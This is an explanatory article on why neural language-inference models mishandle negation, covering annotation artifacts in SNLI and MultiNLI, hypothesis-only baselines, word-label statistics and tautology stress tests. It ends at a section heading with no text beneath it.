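# Why neural language models mishandle negation in entailment: shortcut cues versus compositional semantics

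## Entailment, negation and two ways to reach a label

In natural language inference (NLI), a model assumes that one sentence, the *premise*, is true and labels a second sentence, the *hypothesis*. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if the premise leaves it open. "A woman is playing the violin" entails "A woman is playing an instrument", contradicts "The woman is asleep" and is neutral towards "The woman is a professional musician". Older work often calls this task "recognising textual entailment".

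Researchers like NLI because it demands little besides working out what two sentences mean. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that a system that translates or answers questions may also have to solve other hard problems, such as producing structured output or managing a memory, which makes it difficult to know what a good or bad result reflects.

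Neural networks have often mishandled "not", one of the most common words in English. Many models trained on NLI data predict contradiction when the input contains "not" or "nobody", whatever the sentence means. In other tests, models answer as if the "not" were missing. A model can make either mistake and still get a high overall score, partly because of the task itself and partly because of how people built the data for it.

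### The three labels

Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, gave firmer definitions than the ones above to the two Hebrew speakers who checked their data. Given the premise, the hypothesis must be true under entailment, must be false under contradiction, and may be either under neutral. If the hypothesis adds a plausible detail that the premise omits, the pair is neutral, because a hypothesis can be likely without being entailed. A hypothesis that reverses a stated fact is a contradiction, even if it differs from the premise by a single word.

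The "must" in these definitions is weaker than logical necessity. On a strict reading, two sentences contradict each other only if there is no possible world in which both are true. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, found that standard too narrow to be useful and counted sentences as contradictory if they were extremely unlikely to be true together. On their definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. The correct label in NLI is therefore the one a sensible reader would choose, and sensible readers sometimes disagree.

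Annotators also assume that both sentences describe the same situation. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the need for this assumption with a pair of sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe a single sinking, but the pair is neutral if they may describe two. Both policies have drawbacks. Without the assumption, only broad universal claims could contradict each other, but with it, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court would contradict a sentence about somebody's sandwich, since one event cannot be both.

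Bowman and colleagues adopted a softer version of the second policy by tying every pair to one concrete scene. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, later named this assumption *reference determinacy* and showed how much labels can depend on it. In one of their examples, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators had labeled the pair a contradiction, but it becomes neutral without the assumption that both sentences refer to the same road and moment.

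The convention is necessary for negation because "The man is asleep" and "The man is not asleep" contradict each other only if they describe the same man at the same time.

### How SNLI and MultiNLI came about

Most models in the negation literature learned the task from two large English datasets. One is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues built with about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became three hypotheses, already labeled. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, some puppies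 running to catch a stick as the possible one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one.

The result was 570,152 pairs. As a check, four other workers gave new labels to each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five labels (the original and the four new ones) agreed in 98% of cases, and all five agreed in 58%.

Williams and colleagues followed much the same procedure for the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI), which has 433,000 pairs and involved 387 annotators. They wanted harder text than photo captions, so they took premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and government reports. One person again read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

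This procedure is cheap at scale and yields the three labels in roughly equal numbers, so random guessing is right about a third of the time. But workers who must write a false sentence for one premise after another will look for a quick way to do it, and the quickest is often to negate something. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives a typical example from SNLI. In the premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, and the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to provide for her family. The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Across hundreds of thousands of pairs, the habit of negating made negation words correlate with the contradiction label.

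Negation is only loosely tied to contradiction, though. Among the randomly chosen MultiNLI examples that Williams and colleagues display, one pairs the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" with the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." The pair is labeled a contradiction, although one of the four people who checked it chose neutral. Another premise mentions 8 million in relief in the form of emergency housing, and its hypothesis adds that the money was "still not enough to solve the problem". That pair is neutral despite the "not", because the premise gives no information about whether the money was enough.

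### What negation does to a sentence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes the logician's "not" as an operator that makes a true statement false and a false statement true, and that can apply again to its own output. If "The man is asleep" is true, "The man is not asleep" is false, and a second negation brings back the first sentence. The two sentences are *contradictories* because exactly one of them is true.

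Many opposites are weaker than that. "The wall is black" and "The wall is white" cannot both be true, but both are false of a green wall, so they are *contraries*. "The wall is black" therefore entails "The wall is not white", but "The wall is not white" gives very little information about whether the wall is black. "Asleep" and "awake" are contraries with no middle ground, at least for a living person, so "not awake" means the same as "asleep". To label an NLI pair, a model therefore has to know both that "not" flips truth and how the negated word relates to the words in the other sentence.

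**A negation applies only within its scope**, the part of the sentence that it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives two examples that use the same words in a different order, "With no job will I be happy" and "With no job I will be happy." In the first, the negation covers the whole clause, so the speaker will be unhappy whatever the job. In the second, it covers only the opening phrase, so the speaker will be happy without a job.

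The scope of a negation may also exclude the part of the premise that decides the label. "The man who is not tall is asleep" entails "The man is asleep" because "not" applies only to "tall". Sometimes the scope is ambiguous. "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that nobody left or that not everybody did. If the hypothesis is "Somebody left", the label is contradiction on the first reading and, strictly speaking, neutral on the second.

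Negation reverses entailment. Whoever dances moves, so "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". Dancers are a subset of the people who are moving, so anyone who is not moving is not dancing either, while a person who is not dancing may still be moving in some other way. Linguists call this reversal of entailment *downward monotonicity*.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, illustrate how negation reverses entailment with an example about three children. If the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers, because flowers are plants. The opposite direction is neutral, since children without flowers may be holding ferns. If "not" is removed from both sentences, the two labels swap. The reversal applies only within the scope of the negation, so "The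 man who is not tall is dancing" still entails "The man who is not tall is moving".

### One word, three labels

Because of these properties, the word "not" alone does not determine the label. The pairs below use a few short sentences about the same man at the same moment.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Cue model | Correct label if "not" is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man is asleep. | The man is not awake. | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |
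| The man is asleep. | The man is not asleep. | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |
| The man is asleep. | The man is not tall. | neutral | contradiction | neutral |
| The man is not asleep. | The man is asleep. | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |
| The man is not moving. | The man is not dancing. | entailment | contradiction | neutral |
| The man is not dancing. | The man is not moving. | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

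Suppose one model follows a *lexical cue*, a word whose presence predicts a label in the training data and which the model uses regardless of the rest of the sentence. This model outputs contradiction whenever either sentence contains a negation word. For simplicity, assume it labels every other pair correctly. A second model has a *compositional reading*, which means it works out the label from what the sentence negates, how far the negation reaches and how the two sentences are related. Its answers match the column of correct labels.

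The two models disagree on four of the six pairs. They agree on the pair with "not asleep" in the hypothesis and on the pair where only the premise has a negation. They also agree on every pair in the language without a negation word, and such pairs make up most of any ordinary test.

If a fraction *n* of the test pairs contain a negation word, and a fraction *c* of those are contradictions, the cue model gets a fraction *n*(1 − *c*) of all the pairs wrong. In an invented test of 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 contain a negation word and 800 of those are contradictions, it gets 200 wrong and scores 98%, while the compositional model scores 100%. Real models scored much lower when SNLI and MultiNLI were new. ESIM, then among the strongest systems, got about 87% of SNLI pairs and 72% of MultiNLI pairs right in tests that Williams and colleagues ran, so a two-point loss from negation would have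 been hard to notice among its other errors. On a test made up only of negated pairs, with equal numbers of each of the three labels, *n* is 1 and *c* is one third, so the cue model scores 33%, the same as guessing.

The usual test set cannot reveal the difference because the same workers wrote it under the same instructions as the training set, so negation words go with contradiction in both. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such decision rules *shortcuts* because they do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) cite "not" as a cue for contradiction and observe that the training objective provides little incentive to learn a better rule if a shallow one usually gives the right output.

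Dataset builders still run into the problem. Keinan and Tsarfaty produced contradictions in Hebrew by applying editing rules to entailed sentences, such as swapping one person's name for another's or negating the verb. They then trained a classifier to tell these contradictions from entailments without seeing the premise. For one of their source datasets, the classifier scored 0.98 on contradictions made by negating the verb and 0.52 on those made by swapping names, where chance is 0.50. They dropped verb negation from the rules. This is a reasonable fix for the artifact, but it also removes a good deal of the negation from the benchmark.

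A cue can be subtler than "any negation word means contradiction". McCoy and colleagues counted 261 MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, yet the premise does not entail the hypothesis. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". They suggest that a model could account for all 133 by learning to predict contradiction whenever only the premise contains a negation. This rule looks more like comprehension than a reaction to a single word does, because it compares the two sentences, but it is still a cue. For example, "The man is not awake" entails "The man is asleep", but the rule predicts contradiction.

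### Two opposite failures

A model can mislabel a negated pair by relying too heavily on the negation word or by ignoring it. A *cue error* is a prediction of contradiction, made because a negation word is present, when the true label is entailment or neutral. In the "not tall" pair, the man's height has no bearing on whether he is asleep, yet the cue model still answers contradiction. *Ignored negation* is giving the answer that would be right if the negation word were removed. A model that reads "The man is not asleep" as "The man is asleep" will label that hypothesis an entailment of "The man is asleep". The last column of the table lists the answers such a model would give.

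Large, recent models also ignore negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight language models questions in pairs that differed only by an inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Among the questions a model answered correctly in the plain version, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated one, such as "Madrid" when asked for a city that is *not* the capital of Spain. This happened in 37% to 71% of cases depending on the model, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The task was question answering rather than NLI, so the study could detect ignored negation but not cue errors, because there was no "contradiction" label for a model to default to.

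Real models are probably mixtures of the two imaginary ones. A network may rely on the cue when the rest of the pair provides little evidence, and ignore the negation when the surrounding words match closely. The imaginary models are extremes, useful mainly for working out what we can learn from a given set of test pairs.

The most useful question to ask about each experiment on negation since 2018 is which of the two failures its sentence pairs can detect. Contradictions like "asleep" and "not asleep" can expose a model that ignores negation, but a model that treats "not" as a cue for contradiction will label them all correctly. Pairs in which the negation is irrelevant, as with "not tall", can expose the cue model but not the one that ignores negation.

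The "not awake" pair cannot distinguish the two failures, because both lead to contradiction. The cue model predicts contradiction because it reacts to "not", while a model that ignores negation predicts it because "asleep" and "awake" clash. The pairs with "moving" and "dancing" are the most informative in the table. For each of them, the correct label, the cue error and the ignored negation are three different answers, so a wrong label identifies the failure.

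This works only if the experiment keeps all three labels, and many experiments do not. McCoy and colleagues, for instance, merged neutral and contradiction into a single "non-entailment" label because the distinction was often unclear in their test sentences. That was sensible for studying word overlap and sentence structure. In the table, however, the merger would make the cue model's answer to "not dancing" followed by "not moving" correct, since both neutral and contradiction would count as non-entailment. For "not moving" followed by "not dancing", a model that relies on the cue and a model that ignores negation would give the same wrong answer.

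## Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone: SNLI and MultiNLI

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so one sentence alone should not be enough to determine it. But if the workers who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI tended to add a negation whenever they needed a false sentence, the hypothesis alone could help predict the label. In 2018 several groups of researchers tested for this by training a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises.

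### Classifiers without a premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on only the hypotheses and labels of each dataset, then tested it on unseen hypotheses. FastText uses the single words and pairs of neighboring words in a text and otherwise ignores word order. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3% on SNLI and 35.4% on MultiNLI. FastText scored 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the "matched" test set, whose sentences come from the same kinds of text as the training data, and 52.3% on the "mismatched" set, which uses other kinds of text. Two other classifiers, one of them a neural NLI model with the premise removed, gave similar results.

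The patterns behind these scores reveal the label, and they come from how annotators wrote the examples. Gururangan and colleagues called them *annotation artifacts*.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion at about the same time, using a neural network, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They gave InferSent, then a competitive system on SNLI, only the hypothesis, and it scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. They also tested it on eight other datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten, with the widest margin on SNLI.

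The ten datasets were collected in different ways, so their results can be used to compare collection methods. Multiple Premise Entailment, like SNLI, uses captions of Flickr photographs, but nobody wrote its hypotheses to fit a label. They are simplified versions of existing captions, and people labeled the pairs afterwards. The hypothesis-only model scored 42.4% on this dataset, the same as always guessing the most common label. This suggests that SNLI's hypotheses give away the label because people wrote them to fit it, and not because the data comes from photo captions. However, Multiple Premise Entailment has only about 10,000 pairs, and a classifier trained on so few could miss a weak pattern.

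A high hypothesis-only score does not always point to an artifact. In another of the ten datasets, the hypotheses describe properties of participants in an event, and the model correctly accepted that experts were sentient and denied that a campaign was sentient. This is legitimate knowledge about experts and campaigns, even if it makes the premise unnecessary. Finding out whether negation words are responsible for a score requires examining the words in the hypotheses.

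### Which words reveal the label

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

Here p(word, class) is the proportion of training examples that have both the word and the label, and p(word) and p(class) are the proportions that have the word and the label, respectively. If the word and the label are independent, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The ratio equals p(class | word) / p(class), so PMI measures how much the word raises the probability of the label, and a negative value means that the word lowers it.

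Rare words distort this measure. If a word occurs five times, always in contradictions, its PMI with contradiction is about 1.58 bits (with base-2 logarithms), the highest possible value when the three labels are equally common. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. The five-time word then has counts of 105, 100 and 100, and its PMI drops to about 0.05. Smoothing lowers the PMI of frequent words much less. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the SNLI training hypotheses, always with the label contradiction. With the same smoothing, its PMI would still be about 1.44.

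The words ranked highest for contradiction include "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Other high-ranking words are unrelated to negation, such as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", which probably ranks high because so many of the photographs show dogs. Entailed hypotheses tend to contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", while neutral ones tend to contain additions such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". Length also helps predict the label, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

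Poliak and colleagues used a simpler score, the proportion of a word's occurrences that are in hypotheses with a given label. In the SNLI hypotheses they examined, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in contradictions, and "no" occurred 31 times, 84% of them in contradictions. Of their top ten words for contradiction, three refer to sleep and four ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") express or imply absence.

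The five top-ranked words for contradiction in each dataset are all uncommon. The most frequent one in each appears in 7.6% of contradictions in MultiNLI and 3.2% in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that workers used many shortcuts, including negation.

### Counting negation in MultiNLI

We can calculate how well the negation cue predicts the label from published counts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pooled MultiNLI's public training and development data, removed pairs without an agreed label, shuffled the rest and kept half (206,175 pairs) for training. Many later studies of negation in MultiNLI use the same split. A pair counts as negated if its hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*,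 listed the size of all six groups formed by label and negation.

| Label | With a listed negation word | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 | 68,656 |
| Entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 | 68,897 |
| Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 | 68,622 |
| All | 14,671 | 191,504 | 206,175 |

The six groups add up to exactly 206,175, and the smallest matches the 1,521 that Sagawa and colleagues reported, so the neutral count of 1,992 fits.

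Of the 14,671 hypotheses with a listed word, 11,158 (76.1%) are contradictions. Contradictions make up 33.3% of all pairs, so a pair whose hypothesis has a listed word is about 2.28 times as likely to be a contradiction as a pair drawn from the whole set. The PMI with contradiction is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, about 1.19 bits, and adding 100 to each count would lower it only to about 1.18. The PMI is −1.29 for neutral and −1.69 for entailment.

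But only 7.1% of the hypotheses contain one of the four words. Suppose a program answers "contradiction" whenever it finds a listed word and otherwise answers "entailment", the most common label. It gets 11,158 + 67,376 = 78,534 pairs right, or 38.1%. Always answering "entailment" gets 68,897 right, or 33.4%, so the negation rule adds 4.7 percentage points. FastText scored 18.5 points above the baseline on MultiNLI, so these four words could account for about a quarter of that gain. The comparison is rough because Gururangan and colleagues used a different test set.

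The average PMI over all six groups, weighted by group size, is the *mutual information* between the negation words and the label, about 0.043 bits. Three equally likely labels have 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so learning whether a hypothesis contains a listed word removes less than 3% of it.

So a cue can be very reliable where it applies and still make little difference overall. Following it also lowers accuracy only slightly, since a cue model that reacted only to these four words in the hypothesis would get 3,513 pairs wrong and still score 98.3%.

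The list leaves out "not" and "n't", so "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" counts as a hypothesis without negation, even though it is the kind of negated contradiction that concerned Gururangan and colleagues. The figures above cover only the four listed words, so the full effect of negation in MultiNLI could be larger.

### Why negation goes with contradiction

Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the crowd workers were rushing. A worker who needs a false caption can write that the person is asleep or that nobody is there, and either sentence will be false of nearly any photograph of people doing something. Poliak and colleagues added that the instructions neither guided workers towards less obvious examples nor rewarded them for writing any.

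The example about two dogs in SNLI's guidelines probably shaped some of the workers' habits too. Its true caption contains "animals" and "outdoors", which rank high for entailment in the dataset. Its neutral caption adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and workers often wrote neutral hypotheses the same way. But its false caption, about pets on a couch, contains no negation, so haste is the better explanation for why workers used negation to write contradictions.

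Deleting the contradictions that contain the cue would replace one artifact with another, as Gururangan and colleagues warned. In MultiNLI, removing the 11,158 negated contradictions would leave 3,513 hypotheses with a listed word, of which 57% are neutral and 43% are entailed. Since none is a contradiction, a classifier could learn that "no" rules out contradiction. This rule is also false, but it would be even more reliable in the remaining data than the original rule was before the deletion.

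Deletion also removes correctly labeled examples that a model needs to learn from, such as contradictions formed by negating the premise. Gururangan and colleagues attributed the problem to the uneven distribution of artifacts across labels, and they preferred to balance each artifact instead. Later training methods apply this idea to the six MultiNLI groups.

They also proposed changing the instructions that workers receive. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tested this and found that hypothesis-only models scored lower on data from the new writing procedures than on data from the standard one. This is weak evidence of success, because the training sets were small and the new data may have been of lower quality. Noisier labels can also lower a hypothesis-only score.

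### From a cue in the data to a cue in the model

A normal NLI model sees the premise as well as the hypothesis, so it may or may not use the same patterns as a hypothesis-only classifier. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into *Easy* pairs, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and *Hard* pairs, which it had not. They then trained three strong NLI models of the time on complete pairs: the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), ESIM and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN). The table gives their accuracy in percent.

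| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

All three models scored 20 to 30 points lower on the Hard pairs, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models depend heavily on artifacts. The drop is consistent with that conclusion, but the Hard pairs may also include more ambiguous sentences and doubtful labels, which would lower any reader's score. The Hard pairs are by definition the ones fastText got wrong, so a model that got 71% of them right must have used the premise.

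The split also does not isolate negation. A Hard pair may have an entailed hypothesis that contains "nobody", or a hypothesis with no negation but a misleading cue such as "sleeping".

ELECTRA-Small, a small neural model, reached 89.4% accuracy on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. Román Jaimes argued that any accuracy between chance and 61.6% probably reflects spurious correlations. This does not follow, because two models can give the same correct answer for different reasons. A model given the premise may well label "Nobody is in the pool" a contradiction because the premise mentions a boy in the pool.

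Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the inference. They trained two versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SNLI. The version given both sentences scored 91%, and the version given only the hypothesis scored 70%. They then picked SNLI test pairs that either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labeled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one pair, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the new premise she rides an ox through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed.

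Since the hypothesis is identical before and after the edit, a model that relied on it alone would give the same answer both times. The full RoBERTa model mostly switched to the new label. Srikanth and Rudinger made 50 edited pairs for each of the six possible changes of label, and the model's accuracy averaged 73% across the six. It was highest, at 90%, when a contradiction became an entailment. A bag-of-words model given both sentences scored 16%, so simple word patterns in the new premises did not reveal the label.

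The exception was the change from neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa scored only 42%. An estimate from 50 pairs is imprecise, but this one is far below the other five results, and RoBERTa may have relied on the hypothesis over the premise in many of these cases. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a strong hypothesis-only baseline is a warning that models might be ignoring the premise, but not proof that they are. They also called use of the premise necessary but not sufficient for inference. A model may use the premise and still misjudge what a negation covers. Their edited pairs also mix many kinds of artifacts, so the 90% does not measure how often RoBERTa would stop relying on "nobody" as a cue.

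The clearest demonstration that a model uses "not" as such a cue comes from a related task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a dataset in which a model is given a claim and a reason and must choose which of two *warrants* (unstated assumptions) connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines do. BERT, another pretrained language model, got 77% right in its best run, three points below people with no training in the task.

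Niven and Kao measured each cue's *coverage*, the proportion of questions in which a word occurs in just one of the two warrants, and its *productivity*, how often that warrant is the right one. Across the dataset, "not" has a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%, where a useless word would have a productivity of 50%. In the test portion its productivity is only 52%, so "not" by itself cannot explain BERT's result. Niven and Kao also found many weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "cannot". BERT reached 71% accuracy in its best run when it received only the warrants.

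They removed the cues by adding a copy of each test question with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Every word in the warrants now occurs equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT, trained on the original data, dropped to 53% at best and 50% on average. It could not use the claim to choose between the warrants, though the claim was included in both versions. This is better evidence that BERT relied on the cues than the warrants-only score, which shows only that the cues were available.

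BERT's failure here and RoBERTa's relative success on SNLI are compatible. Niven and Kao had 1,210 training examples, compared with about 550,000 in SNLI, and choosing a warrant often requires outside knowledge, for example about monopolies. A model may fall back on cues when it cannot learn anything better from its training data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong, repeats the point that a successful partial-input baseline establishes that a cue exists, but finding out whether models use it usually takes new examples that break the cue.

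### When a hypothesis-only test finds nothing

A low hypothesis-only score doesn't guarantee clean data either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by building a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, where only the combination gives the label. For example, A in the premise with B in the hypothesis means entailment, while A with F means contradiction. A classifier that gets one sentence learns nothing from its code word, but a classifier that gets both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

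Real data contain milder versions of the same thing. Feng and colleagues gave BERT the SNLI hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, cutting its errors by 15%. In one of the newly solved pairs, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the noun is "camera". Similar training premises describe children smiling at a camera, so "camera" helps the model answer "contradiction", although a camera is no evidence about crying.

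Negation cues can also depend on both sentences. McCoy and colleagues suspected one such cue in MultiNLI, a rule that predicts contradiction when only the premise contains a negation, which no hypothesis-only classifier could find.

In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two 27-billion-parameter models achieved F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of only 21% to 29% from the hypothesis alone, which the researchers took as a sign that the data were free of simple artifacts. But a model can't learn the habits of a dataset's writers unless it first trains on their hypotheses, as fastText did. A model can also score below 33% without any reasoning. If it answers "neutral" to everything because it has no premise, its F1 averaged over three equally common labels is about 17%.

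### Inference data written by language models

Language models aren't rushed or paid per caption, so they might write hypotheses with fewer shortcuts than hurried workers do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for about a third of the SNLI training premises. They checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, a slightly higher rate than for the original SNLI.

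The machine-written hypotheses were much easier to classify without the premise than SNLI's. Given only the hypothesis, a BERT model scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sets, compared with 72% on SNLI. A word-counting classifier restricted to the ten most informative words scored over 60% on every machine-written set but barely beat the most-common-label baseline on SNLI.

Negation accounts for part of this in Mistral. "Not" occurs 8,068 times in its 133,629 training hypotheses, 94% of them in contradictions, so roughly one in six of its contradictions contains the word. "No" is also among Mistral's ten leading words for contradiction. The lists for GPT-4 and Llama 2 contain no plain negation word. GPT-4 used a different shortcut, describing people as swimming, which contradicts most captions as reliably as "nobody" does. About a third of its contradictions contain "swimming",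 and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times.

The models reproduced some of the human writers' habits. A BERT model trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. "Sleeping" is a strong sign of contradiction in SNLI, GPT-4's data and Llama 2's data. "Couch", which comes from the false caption in the SNLI guidelines, is a strong sign of contradiction in SNLI and Mistral's data. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and handled each premise separately, so the models could not follow the advice to workers not to reuse a sentence. All three models are now several generations old, and newer ones could show different patterns or fewer.

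Román Jaimes instead used newer models as editors. GPT-5 mini rewrote SNLI premises so that the label changed, and a panel of models discarded any pair on which its members disagreed. The hypothesis stayed the same, so a sentence beginning with "Nobody is" now occurred once as a contradiction and once as an entailment. In the resulting test pairs, the probability of the original label given a phrase like "nobody is" fell from almost 1 to 0.5. Building the pairs this way removes the cue regardless of any patterns in the model's writing. Those patterns would now be in the premises, which a hypothesis-only classifier does not receive.

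## Adding irrelevant negation: tautologies and single trigger words

An easy way to test whether a full NLI model follows the negation cue is to take a pair with a known label and add a negation word where it shouldn't affect that label. Nothing else in the pair changes, so any change in the prediction comes from the addition. If the prediction changes to contradiction, the likely cause is that the model followed the cue.

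This inference assumes that the added words don't change the correct label and that the model is reacting to the negation in them rather than to their oddness. Researchers have tried adding a tautology to the end of the hypothesis and a single word to the front, and at least one of these assumptions is doubtful in each version.

### "And false is not true"

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) took 100 errors from a strong MultiNLI model, a stack of recurrent networks by Nie and Bansal, and sorted them by probable cause. They attributed 29 to word overlap between premise and hypothesis and could find no cause for 26. In 13, a strong negation word such as "no" or "not" seemed to have led the model to predict contradiction for an entailed or neutral hypothesis. In one of these, the premise says that enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway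 production of *The Lion King* "dwindles", and the entailed hypothesis says that the show "is no longer enthusiastically attended".

The model got about a quarter of the ordinary pairs wrong, so 13% of its errors is only about 3% of those pairs. The errors were also diagnosed by eye, and a model that had never learned what "dwindles" means could make the same mistake even if "no" had no effect on it.

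To test the suspicion on thousands of pairs, Naik and colleagues used a small piece of propositional logic. Let *p* be the premise, *h* the hypothesis and *t* a tautology, a statement that is true in every situation. Then "*h* and *t*" is true exactly when *h* is true:

- If *p* entails *h*, then *p* also entails "*h* and *t*".
- If *p* rules out *h*, then *p* also rules out "*h* and *t*".
- If *p* leaves *h* open, it leaves "*h* and *t*" open too.

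Naik et al. (2018) appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set, so that "The country's history has been turbulent" became "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true." The "not" applies only to the added clause, which is always true, so a compositional reading leaves every label unchanged.

All six models tested did much worse on the altered pairs. Nie and Bansal's model fell from 74.2% to 39.5% on the matched set. The model that did best on the altered pairs, an ensemble of recurrent networks with an attention mechanism, fell from 73.7% to 52.4%.

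### The errors went to neutral

The 39.5% accuracy is consistent with a severe negation cue effect, since a model that always answered "contradiction" would score about 33%. A model that always answered "neutral" would score about the same, though, so accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

Naik and colleagues therefore compared the types of error models made on the altered and original pairs. They found that every model produced more false neutrals on the altered pairs, answering "neutral" when the right label was entailment or contradiction. The models did not mislabel more entailed or neutral pairs as contradictions.

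The rise in false neutrals counts against both of the failures that the test might have exposed. A model that relied on cue words would answer "contradiction" because of the "not". So would a model that ignored the negation, because without "not" the added clause is "false is true", which makes the whole hypothesis false.

The finding is easy to miss because later papers tend to describe the test by the suspicion that motivated it. For example, Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* that "not" may confuse the model into predicting contradiction. That was a reasonable expectation in 2018, but the results did not confirm it.

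Naik and colleagues' explanation is that the models relied on shared words, leaning towards entailment when most words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. The words "false", "is" and "true" usually don't occur in the premise, so adding them makes the two sentences look less related. The length of the hypothesis may also contribute, since neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be the longest and the tautology adds five words.

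### What "not" itself costs

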